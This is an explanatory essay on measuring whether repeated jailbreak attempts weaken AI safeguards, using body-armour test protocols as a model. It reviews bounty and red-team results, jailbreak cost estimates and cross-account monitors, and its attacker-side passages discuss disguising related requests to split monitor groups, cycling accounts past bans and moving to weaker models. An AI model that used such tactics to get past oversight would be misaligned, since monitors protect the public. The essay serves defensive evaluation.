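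The service can also make attempts dependent on one another. Broadwater warns that shared state, temporary server conditions and rate limits could make answers resemble one another. A hundred attempts would then contain less information than a hundred independent ones, and a tester who ignored this would be too confident in the result.

The experiments also leave out many of the protections around a commercial model. Hughes and colleagues switched off the optional safety filter on Google's Gemini, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. Many of the other tests ran open models on the researchers' own computers, where no company could notice a suspicious pattern or close an account. A forecast for 10,000 attempts applies only if an attacker can make that many against the same system. If a service bans an account after 50 attempts, the attacker needs another account to continue.

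## The case that repeated attacks teach both attacker and developer

When a jailbreak attempt fails, the attacker learns that one approach didn't work, and a developer who is watching gets a new example of what attackers are trying. The next attempt may then be more or less likely to succeed than the last, even though nothing has damaged the safeguard.

A shooter can learn about armour in the same way. Someone who notices that bullets get through near the joints between tiles can aim there from then on. A crack weakens only the plate that has it, but this knowledge helps against every panel of the same design, including new ones. Similarly, a jailbreak that works for one person will probably work for others, because an AI model's users face the same weights and largely the same classifiers.

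Developers can also respond faster than armour makers. An army that discovers a weak joint has to make new plates and hand them out, whereas an AI company can update one classifier and protect all its users at once.

### What a refusal gives away

Suppose an attacker has 1,024 ideas for a jailbreak and exactly one of them works. If each refusal rules out only the idea just tried, the attacker needs about 512 attempts on average to find the one that works. If each response lets the attacker rule out half of the remaining ideas, ten attempts are enough, even though the safeguard is equally strong.

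Real refusals probably fall in between. An explained refusal may reveal which part of the request caused the problem, while a bare error message reveals less. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and a less capable model answers instead. This is fair to people with innocent questions, but it also shows an attacker which layer stopped them.

Attackers can share what they learn, and a universal jailbreak is especially worth sharing because most of the work goes into finding it. If it takes H hours to find and u hours to use, and it works m times before the developer blocks it, the average time per harmful answer is:

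**H/m + u**

A jailbreak might take 30 hours to find and ten minutes to use. If the developer blocks it after ten uses, each harmful answer takes the attacker a little over three hours on average. If the developer blocks it only after 1,000 uses, the average drops to about 12 minutes. Attackers can raise the number of uses, m, by sharing the jailbreak, and a developer can lower it by noticing and patching quickly.

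### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two large tests of the company's first classifiers, both on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the first, 183 outsiders spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten, and nobody found one. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power, so it might not have been practical to deploy.

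The second test was a week-long public challenge in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question had more than 300,000 chats over roughly 3,700 hours. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak. Another came close to a universal jailbreak but had to feed the model parts of the answer to the last question. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

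Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, so the late successes had to come from something the attackers did. If each of the four had been equally likely to succeed on any day, the chance of all four succeeding in the last two days would have been about 0.7%. Learning is an obvious explanation, but participants also needed time to work through eight levels, and the cash prizes Anthropic announced on the third day probably made them try harder.

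The challenge was also easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas somebody trying to make a chemical weapon would have to test the instructions. In normal use, Anthropic could have investigated people who kept setting off the classifiers, and updated the classifiers when it found a weakness.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the system, the last a production version that Anthropic tested on real traffic in December 2025. Paid red-teamers attacked each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each scoring at least half as high for detail as an unprotected model's answer.

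| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system with internal probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

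The discovery rate fell by almost three-quarters from the first system to the last, without an increase in refusals. Much of the improvement came from studying successful attacks, such as the coded replies that led the developer to switch to an exchange classifier.

The vulnerability counts are small, though. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 vulnerabilities, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. But the red-teamers who attacked the two newest systems received practice questions and the grading criteria, which should have made their job easier, so the improvement could be larger than it appears in the table.

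Discovery times follow a less regular pattern. Red-teamers found four jailbreaks that could answer all eight questions on the oldest system, taking an average of 27 hours by their own estimates. The only such jailbreak for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. But the high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took 33 hours on average, and the production system's single vulnerability took 30. With so few cases, one unusually skilled or lucky person can change the average a lot.

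The 1,736 hours of attacks on the production system produced no universal jailbreak. That is encouraging, but a bounty programme only measures what its participants can do. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system either, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Getting past a classifier can also make the answers worse, so an attacker who learns to evade the safeguard may end up with a less useful model. When Cunningham and colleagues used two kinds of jailbreak to ask Claude Opus 4 graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between the two results suggests that the loss of accuracy depends on the jailbreak, and that attackers could find methods with a smaller loss.

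### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems that came out six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Its experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. The older system took about ten minutes of expert time and the newer one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

Part of that difference comes from what the experts already knew. The ten-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the seven-hour attack required them to invent a new universal jailbreak. If somebody published the newer jailbreak, the next attacker might also need only minutes, until the developer blocked it. The difference is still good evidence of progress, because the known methods apparently no longer worked.

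The progress was also uneven. The institute found some other recent systems much easier to jailbreak, and the best-defended models often had weaker safeguards outside biology. More capable models were not reliably safer, and in one of the institute's comparisons, differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks. The institute attributes the improvements mainly to the effort companies put into their defences, so developers have to learn deliberately.

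Hours of human effort may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 the institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI has measured effort in money instead. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July with 1,000 jailbreaks that a program assembled at random from known building blocks and 500 that experts assembled from the same kinds of blocks. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one area, such as biology or computer security.

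| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided ones | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The table shows how much knowledge helps an attacker. An expert's jailbreak was about 12 times as likely to be universal as a random one against Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues also found that the experts did best against the same models and in the same areas as random search. The experts seem to have aimed better at existing weak points, like a shooter who knows where the armour's joints are, rather than discovered a new kind of weakness.

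However, these experts were using what they already knew. The tests left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, so they don't measure how quickly someone learns during an attack. An adaptive attacker might do better, including against the two models that withstood the tests. Even when 1,000 random tries find no universal jailbreak, up to about 0.3% of such jailbreaks could still be universal.

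An attacker who learns that one model is hard to break can also switch to another. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that overall security depends heavily on the weakest leading model that attackers can reach. A patch to Claude protects Claude's users from misuse of that model, but a determined attacker may respond by moving to a competitor whose safeguards cost $58 to break.

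Even so, a defence that only delays attackers can be worth having. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a given capability usually becomes cheaper to build over time, so dangerous abilities will eventually spread. Protecting the most capable models well at first gives others time to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software.

### Patches, bans and links between accounts

Most attackers reword a harmful request, disguise it or split it into parts that look innocent. A developer who catches a successful attempt can train the safeguard on similar attempts. Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic examples, so its staff can revise the written rules to cover a new attack and have Claude generate many examples in different languages and styles. The training data also includes harmless requests, so that the classifier doesn't block everything that looks vaguely like an attack.

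A patch makes a known attack less likely to work for anyone who tries it, but it may not stop a similar one. Timm and colleagues adapted the public jailbreaks they collected because they expected companies to have patched the exact wording of popular ones. The underlying mechanism often carried over to a new version. Fixes can also leave other areas exposed. Expert-guided testing found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more, in every other area.

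A broader patch blocks more variants of a jailbreak, but also more harmless requests. Suppose each patch blocks an extra 0.1% of harmless requests. After ten such patches, the service would refuse about 1% of them, unless the developer also made the classifier more precise. This gives attackers an indirect way to cause trouble, because each new jailbreak puts pressure on the developer to add a patch that makes the product slightly more frustrating to use.

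Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have a harder problem. They can release a safer version, but they cannot patch copies already downloaded. Users can also remove the trained refusals for little money and switch off any separate classifiers. Attackers can keep learning about a downloaded model while its original safeguards stay unchanged.

Account bans make it harder to learn by trial and error. At the production system's rate of one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, an attacker who lost an account after every 50 attempts would go through almost 4,000 accounts on average. That is a serious obstacle if each account needs a payment card or an identity check, but less of one if it needs only an email address. A banned attacker also keeps everything they have learned. Mistaken bans can do serious harm too, since a security researcher or biologist whose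 legitimate work sets off the classifiers could lose access for all their other work.

A new account normally starts with a clean record, but a developer can look for similar requests across accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this in real time. It scores each request for suspiciousness and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group has collected enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reviews them together and decides whether to block the latest one. Because this review is rare, the monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

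The researchers tested the monitor on simulated hacking campaigns in which an AI agent spread its work over many accounts. In traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of the campaigns while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor that looked at one conversation at a time caught 55% at the same rate of false alarms. To catch 85% of the campaigns, the new monitor had to interrupt 4.3% of harmless conversations, compared with 9% for the standard one.

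A false-alarm rate of 1.47% would still mean 14,700 interruptions a day on a service with a million harmless conversations a day. The monitor's advantage was also smaller when there was more harmless traffic to search through, which is a concern for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

Brown and colleagues then let six red-teamers attack successive versions of the monitor for two months. The red-teamers could see its scores and groupings and made over 100,000 attacks using 1,159 user IDs. They learned to disguise related requests so that the monitor put them in separate groups. The researchers responded by having it check several neighbouring groups at once. They also found that ambiguous requests stayed in the monitor's memory for too long and caused false alarms, so they changed which requests it showed to the reviewing model.

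In the exercise, the monitor unexpectedly also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the red-teamers kept reusing variants of the same prompt even when they switched user IDs. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, so a later variant could be more likely to fail than an early one. The opposite happens with a ceramic tile, because cracks from earlier hits make it easier for the next bullet to penetrate.

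It also makes learning harder for the attacker. The easiest way to improve a jailbreak is to slightly change one that nearly worked, but the monitor checks for that pattern. An attacker can avoid it by making each attempt look unrelated to the last, but then they can build less on what they have learned. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works very hard to disguise their attempts can still make some progress.

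The developer must keep records to look for such patterns. For Fable 5 and models of similar or greater ability, Anthropic now requires all traffic to be retained for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, partly to find attacks that run across many requests. It has said it won't train new Claude models on the data and will log any staff access. Customers give up some privacy, and a patient attacker could try to spread attempts over more than a month.

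### The Fable 5 bypass

In the month before it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards. An outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic wrote at the launch that preventing all universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough to detect and stop before anyone used them on a large scale.

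Three days later, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The order barred access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, but the company understood the concern to be about a jailbreak.

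Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June when the government lifted the controls, gives the fullest account of the bypass. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic considered this a minor jailbreak. In its tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic believed the technique had reached only into the classifiers' safety margin. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government evidently took it seriously enough to act. But if weaker models could do the same work, the bypass gave an attacker little new.

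Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that targets the technique, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic says the new classifier succeeds against that technique over 99% of the time. It says the model may still give some information in a very small fraction of cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker. It also reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

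The weakness was probably there at launch, and the Amazon researchers found it. Nothing in this episode suggests that the safeguard had worn down. Once Anthropic also knew about the weakness, the same technique became much less likely to work for anyone, including people who had never tried it.

The 99% figure, however, covers only the technique in Amazon's report, and a modified version might do better. A 99% block rate would also leave each try with up to a 1% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success grows over many tries if nobody intervenes. The patch's new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

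FAR.AI's mid-July tests provide some outside evidence on the redeployed model, since none of their 1,500 jailbreaks was universal against Fable 5. They can't show how much the new classifier contributed, because FAR.AI did not run the same tests on the June version. They also applied a stricter standard than Amazon's researchers had needed to meet. A bypass that unlocks one kind of task would have counted as universal only if it worked on most of the requests in an area.

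To learn about future jailbreaks, Anthropic also opened a programme on the bug-bounty platform HackerOne where researchers can report them, and began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It started drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed criteria are how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill and retrying it needs, and how easily others could get it. A jailbreak that works on the first try and is already online would score high on the last two, because an attacker would have almost nothing left to learn.

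The company has since relaxed some of its safeguards as well. Fable 5 launched with deliberately broad restrictions on biology and chemistry, which sent most requests in those fields to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, announced an update that cut these diversions by about 85% for biology in the company's tests. Users gained a lot at little risk if the update mainly made the classifiers better at recognising harmless questions. But if it mainly narrowed the safety margin, a future bypass as small as Amazon's could come closer to material that does real harm.

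## What measurement would show wear

A cumulative success rate can rise even while a developer strengthens the safeguard, because later attempts cannot undo an attacker's earlier success.

Four quite different histories can produce the same total after 100 attempts:

| What happens during the 100 attempts | Cumulative rate | Chance that attempt 101 works |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes, and each attempt has a 1% chance | 63% | 1% |
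| Damage raises the chance steadily from 0.5% to 1.5% | 63% | 1.5% |
| The attacker's prompts get better, raising the chance from 0.5% to 1.5% | 63% | 1.5% |
| The developer's patches lower the chance from 1.5% to 0.5% | 63% | 0.5% |

The shape of the whole curve is more informative than its endpoint, but it is not enough to show wear. If the success rate of the next attempt keeps rising, the odds are not fixed, but either wear or attacker learning could be the cause. If the rate falls, the developer may have repaired something, or the easy requests may have dropped out, as in the earlier two-group example.

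A steepening line on a logarithmic plot of the share of unanswered requests can also look like a safeguard weakening. In one of Biroli's runs, the slope grew from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, although the model did not change during the run.

### What each explanation predicts

A tester can learn much more by attacking one copy of the system and leaving another alone. The tester then sends both copies a probe set, a fixed collection of test inputs that the attack never used, and compares the results.

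| Explanation | Attacker's per-attempt success rate | Probes on the attacked system, compared with the untouched copy | After a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear | Rises even if the method stays the same | More succeed | The gap closes if the reset clears the damage |
| Fresh draws | Stays level for each request, though the average for unanswered requests falls | No difference | No change |
| Attacker learning | Rises as the method improves | No difference | The attacker keeps the better method |
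| Developer repair | Falls | Fewer succeed | A patch survives a new chat, but a new account may escape a restriction on the old one |

The probes separate wear from attacker learning because they don't improve during the attack. A tester can also replay the attacker's best prompt on the untouched copy. If it works equally well there, the attacker has found a better prompt, but if it works only on the attacked system, the earlier attempts have changed that system.

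The untouched copy has to stay as it was before the attack. If a developer patches both copies, comparing them will no longer show the repair. Wear and repair can also cancel out. If a long conversation makes the attacked copy's model more likely to comply while account monitoring makes its classifiers stricter, the two copies could have the same failure rate. Testers can check for this by measuring each layer separately.

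### Two shots at sixty plates

Researchers made the same kind of comparison when they deliberately cracked some armour plates, then shot both cracked and undamaged plates from the same batches. Military testers also look for damage from earlier hits when they decide whether to accept a new design.

*Standardization of Hard Body Armor Testing* (2010), from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), sets out a minimum test for new designs of hard body armour. Testers shoot 60 plates twice each with the same type of bullet and score the first and second shots separately. A shot counts as a penetration failure only if something gets through both the plate and the soft armour behind it and reaches the clay block at the back.

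For each set of 60 shots, testers calculate a lower confidence bound on the armour's chance of stopping a bullet. A bound calculated this way falls at or below the true chance at least 90% of the time. The bound has to reach 90% for first shots and 70% for second shots.

| First shots that get through, out of 60 | Share stopped | Lower confidence bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 96.2% | Pass |
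| 1 | 98.3% | 93.7% | Pass |
| 2 | 96.7% | 91.4% | Pass |
| 3 | 95.0% | 89.2% | Fail |

Three failures are too many, even though the armour stopped 95% of the bullets. Armour with only a 90% chance of stopping each bullet would let three or fewer through about 13.7% of the time, which is above the 10% risk the rule allows. It would let two or fewer through only 5.3% of the time.

By the same calculation, a design can pass with 13 second-shot failures out of 60, but not with 14. According to the National Academies, DOT&E's draft set the second-shot requirement at 80%, which would have allowed only seven failures. DOT&E lowered it after talks with the Army and the US Special Operations Command, during efforts to make the standards achievable with existing designs. The lower requirement therefore allows for damage from the first hit but doesn't measure it. A design could pass with two failures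 on each set of shots and show no sign of wear.

The test can also give the wrong result by chance. A design that stops 98% of first shots has about a 12% chance of failing, and one that stops only 90% has about a 5% chance of passing. Testers could meet the first-shot requirement with 22 plates if they allowed no failures, but the 98% design would then fail about 36% of the time. The larger test therefore mainly benefits manufacturers of good armour.

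Testers put six of the 60 plates through a drop test before shooting them. They X-ray the dropped plates and aim the first shot at the worst crack or, if they find none, at the crown, the most curved part of the plate. A random shot might hit sound ceramic and make a dropped plate look better than it is.

The second shot at a dropped plate lands 5 to 6 inches (about 130 to 150 mm) from the first. In the Special Operations Command's older test, the shots were only 4 inches apart, and the National Academies note that the wider spacing may be less demanding. The measured wear therefore depends partly on how far apart the shots land.

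### Separating order from location

In the Army's older test, testers always fired the first shot near an edge and aimed the second at the plate's weakest point, so they couldn't tell whether a difference between the shots came from the earlier damage or from the location. They also fired the second shot only if the plate had stopped the first, so the second-shot results left out the worst plates.

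In the 2010 test, 27 plates take the first shot near an edge and the second at the crown, and another 27 take them in the opposite order. An analyst can compare edge shots at fresh plates with edge shots at plates already hit at the crown. A plate gets its second shot even if the first went through. The National Academies explain that the Army's statisticians had found differences in performance between the two orders.

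Each group has few plates, though. Suppose 1 of 27 edge shots gets through when fired first and 4 of 27 get through when fired second. If the order made no difference, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would still occur about 35% of the time. DOT&E's pass rule combines all the locations, which makes the overall result more reliable but hides this comparison.

DOT&E called its protocol a first version and planned to update it at least once a year, so current military rules may differ. More recently, the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), which sets the US standard for police body armour, added a rotating shot order in July 2025 for tests that measure the V50 of hard armour (NIJ, 2025).

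For plates that take six shots, NIJ numbers six positions laid out like the dots on a die. Testers shoot the first plate in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. They start the second plate at position 2 and finish at position 1, start the third at position 3, and so on. After six plates, each position has been shot first once, second once, and so on up to sixth. This rotation keeps testers from mistaking a weak corner for damage that builds up from shot to shot.

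Under this rotation, position 3 always comes straight after position 2, except on the plate where it comes first. If a hit at position 2 is especially bad for position 3, this design can't separate that effect from an ordinary weakness at position 3. A random order for each plate would help, but balancing the positions equally well would then take more plates.

The latest of the three addenda to the current standard listed on NIJ's *Find compliant armor* page, from November 2025, changed the definition of a complete penetration but not the rotation (NIJ, 2025). Under that definition, a hard plate fails if a piece of ceramic breaks through the cover on its back. In DOT&E's penetration score, that piece wouldn't count if the soft armour caught it. Failure rates from the two tests are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same plate.

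### An attacked system and an untouched copy

A tester could adapt these methods to an AI system as follows. First, the tester writes the attack in advance, for example as 100 jailbreak attempts with fixed wording. The probe set is a separate collection of harmful requests, some close to the attack's subject and others unrelated to it. The tester runs the attack on one copy of the system, sends the same probes to both copies, and subtracts:

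**wear = success rate on the attacked system − success rate on the untouched copy**

A positive result means the attack left the safeguard weaker. The tester can repeat the experiment after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts to see whether the damage builds up, levels off or appears only after many attempts.

Writing the attack in advance stops the attacker from learning during the test, but it also makes the test less realistic, because real attackers change their prompts when something fails. An adaptive attack would better test how long the system resists attack, but it couldn't separate wear from the attacker's learning.

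A tester can save a conversation after the attack, make hundreds of identical copies and send one probe to each, so that no probe affects another. In this respect, a conversation is easier to test than an armour plate, which can be shot only once in a given damaged condition because each shot damages it further.

The attacked conversation is longer than an empty chat, and length alone might weaken the safeguard, as OpenAI has warned. A tester should therefore add a third group in which the model has an equally long but harmless conversation. If the probes succeed equally often after both long conversations, length probably matters more than the attack.

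The probe set should also contain harmless requests. If the attacked model starts refusing recipes and homework questions as well as dangerous requests, it has become more restrictive in general. If it becomes more willing to help with everything, the problem may go beyond its safeguards.

Some probes should target likely weak points, like the shots at the worst crack. A tester could choose requests that came close to succeeding in an earlier trial. But some of those near misses will have been luck, so the same requests will usually do a little worse on a second try. Sending them to both copies keeps the tester from mistaking this drop for a stronger safeguard.

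Testing the two copies at different times can also mislead. If a developer changes a server setting between Monday and Tuesday, a tester who probed one copy on each day could mistake the change for wear. A National Academies committee suspected a similar problem in armour tests. The clay behind the plates comes out of a warm oven, and the committee expected dents to differ between a block that has been out for 10 minutes and one that has been out for 40. In its July 2025 addendum, NIJ lets testers use a clay block for up to 45 minutes after the last drop in its calibration check. An AI tester can avoid much of the problem by switching between the two copies in random order throughout the day.

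The tester should also put the attack prompts in a new random order for each run. This check doesn't need an untouched copy. If the tester shuffles the same 100 prompts for each of many conversations, the prompts in 90th place will be, on average, as strong as those in fifth place. If the ones in 90th place succeed more often, something about the earlier conversation has made them more effective.

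This works only if the tester continues each run after a jailbreak succeeds. Stopping at the first harmful answer would remove the runs in which the safeguard was weakest, just as the Army's older test removed the worst plates.

### Finding where the damage is stored

Repeating the probes after different kinds of reset can show which part of the system holds the damage:

| Where the tester sends the probes | What can still carry over from the attack | What extra successes would suggest |
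|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | Chat history, stored memories, account record and anything shared between accounts | Some kind of wear |
| New conversation, same account | Stored memories, account record and anything shared between accounts | Damage beyond the chat history |
| New account | Reviewers' workload, links between accounts and any changes to the shared system | Damage that affects other users |
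| After an update | Anything the model or classifiers learned from the attack | Damage from training |

Suppose 1% of probes succeed on the untouched copy. After the attack, 4% succeed in the same conversation, 1.5% in a new conversation on the same account, and 1% on a new account. The total wear is 3 percentage points. Starting a new conversation removes 2.5 of them, so most of the wear was in the conversation history. The other 0.5 points came from something tied to the account, such as a stored memory.

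If the probes instead succeed less often in a new conversation on the old account than on the untouched copy, the account's record has probably made the safeguards stricter. A new account might then return the success rate to normal. That would be evidence of developer repair and of how easily an attacker can escape it.

Accounts are harder to test than conversations because a tester can't normally copy an account. If a service restricts an account halfway through the probes, the restriction affects every later probe, so 2,300 probes on one account are not 2,300 independent results. The tester would need many attacked accounts and many untouched ones, with only a few probes on each. An outsider would also need the developer's permission, since opening hundreds of accounts to send harmful requests would look like a real attack.

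The comparison after an update is the most difficult because the updated model may behave differently for many reasons unrelated to the attack. To isolate the effect of the attack data, the developer would have to train the update twice, with and without that data, and keep everything else the same.

### How many probes it takes

A small increase in a small failure rate takes a surprisingly large test to detect. Let p₁ be the success rate on the untouched copy and p₂ the rate on the attacked one. The number of independent probes that each copy needs is approximately:

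**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²**

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm in either direction to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size.

| Untouched copy | Attacked system | Probes needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 1% | 5% | about 280 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
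| 1% | 1.5% | about 7,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |

A tester needs about 2,300 probes per copy to tell a 1% rate from a 2% rate. With only 60 per group, as in the armour test, the tester could reliably detect a rise from 2% to roughly 16%, but probably not one from 2% to 5%.

Wear may be impractical to measure in the best-protected systems. Anthropic's red-teamers succeeded once in 198,000 attempts, and detecting a doubling of that rate would take nearly five million probes for each copy. Stronger probes that already succeed about 10% of the time would require far fewer attempts, although wear might affect them differently from weaker ones.

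The probes also need enough variety. A tester could collect 2,300 answers by sending 23 requests 100 times each, but the result would be weak evidence about other requests. Sending both copies the same requests at least keeps the tester from mistaking a difference in difficulty for wear.

Armour testers get more information from each shot by measuring the dent in the clay behind the plate. Two plates can both stop the bullet, yet the dent can be 20 mm deep behind one and 40 mm behind the other. DOT&E's limit is 44 mm, with a more lenient statistical requirement for the second shot than for the first.

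AI developers could do something similar with classifier scores. Suppose a classifier blocks anything that scores above 0.5. If its average score for harmful probes falls from 0.9 to 0.7 after an attack, it may still block all of them, but the fall would be an early sign of weakness. For trained refusals, a developer could measure how likely the model is to begin its reply with a refusal. The National Academies found that dent depths might not always follow the bell curve that DOT&E's calculation assumes, and classifier scores may not either. A small shift in the average can matter less than a few probes that score just below the threshold.

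A test that finds no difference doesn't prove there is none. If exactly 1% of 2,300 probes succeed on each copy, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about ±0.6 percentage points, so the true success rate could have risen from 1% to about 1.6%.

The Pentagon puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, whose armour fails unless the test gives enough evidence that it's good. An AI developer could accept a similar rule that requires it to show, with 90% confidence, that an attack raises the success rate by less than half a percentage point. If the true rate were 1% on both copies, testing each with about 3,600 probes would give the developer an 80% chance of passing.

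A single attack is much weaker evidence. Suppose an attacker fails 68 times and succeeds on the 69th attempt. This can happen even if the earlier attempts did nothing to wear the safeguard down. If every attempt has the same 1% chance of success, the median first success comes at attempt 69. About half of attackers would first succeed between attempts 29 and 138, and one in 20 would still have no success after 298.

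### When the judge makes mistakes

Large tests usually need an AI judge. At the 1% false-alarm rate that Nguyen and colleagues used as an example, about 63% of 100-attempt runs would contain at least one false success. One such run therefore can't show that a safeguard failed, let alone that it wore down.

Comparing two copies makes this problem smaller, because the judge makes mistakes on both. Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for the share of replies that a judge will flag, based on how many harmful replies it catches and how many harmless ones it wrongly flags. If both of those rates are the same for the two copies, the formula leads to a simple result:

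**measured difference = (share of harmful replies caught − share of harmless replies wrongly flagged) × true difference**

If a judge catches 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, true success rates of 1% and 2% will appear as about 1.8% and 2.6%. The difference shrinks from 1 percentage point to about 0.8 and the false alarms add noise, so the tester needs about 5,400 probes for each copy instead of 2,300.

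A more serious problem arises if the judge makes more mistakes on one copy than on the other. Replies late in an attacked conversation may be longer, stranger or full of words from the earlier requests. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of those replies but only 1% of replies in a new chat, the safeguard's failure rate will appear to have doubled, even if neither copy gave a harmful answer. Running more probes would make the tester more confident in this wrong conclusion.

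Requiring two judges to agree can reduce false alarms. In Biroli's manual check, 88% of the answers that both judges flagged were harmful, a higher share than for either judge alone.

But people also rated about 3% of the answers that both judges had passed as harmful (margin of error 1% to 9%). The judges had correctly flagged less than 1% of all answers, so if the 3% estimate is right, they missed at least three harmful answers for each one that either of them caught.

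People should therefore check a random sample of the answers the judge passed, as well as those it flagged, for both copies and without knowing which copy each answer came from. They also need to agree beforehand on what counts as harmful, just as armour testers have to agree on what counts as a penetration.

### What developers and evaluators report

OpenAI and Anthropic report how often attackers succeed, while the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI estimate the time or money it takes to find a universal jailbreak. None of these figures comes from comparing an attacked system with an untouched copy.

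Some academic studies come closer to isolating wear but don't fully do so. Salmani and Lewis used simulated users who could adapt. Yang and colleagues compared multi-turn attacks with repeated single attempts, but the two differ in wording as well as conversation history.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend that if a jailbreak attack gets five attempts at a request, researchers also send the unmodified request five times, to see how much of the success comes from the extra attempts alone. They also recommend publishing success rates for several numbers of attempts, keeping every prompt and reply in order (including failed calls and retries), and repeating the whole experiment to see how much the results vary.

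These recommendations are meant to make comparisons between attacks fairer, but the ordered records would also help researchers look for wear by checking whether a given prompt worked more often late in a sequence than early on. For this check, the records would also need to show which attempts shared a conversation or account, when the developer changed the system, and whether the test continued after the first success.

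Outside researchers can already run the conversation test on any model that lets them supply a chat history, including open models on their own computers. They can't fully test a commercial service's account monitoring or see how its reviewers respond to many alerts at once. Normally, only the developer can freeze a complete copy of the service, including its private classifiers, or train an update with and without the attack data. Training a large model twice would be very expensive, but a developer could start with a safety classifier, which is usually much smaller.
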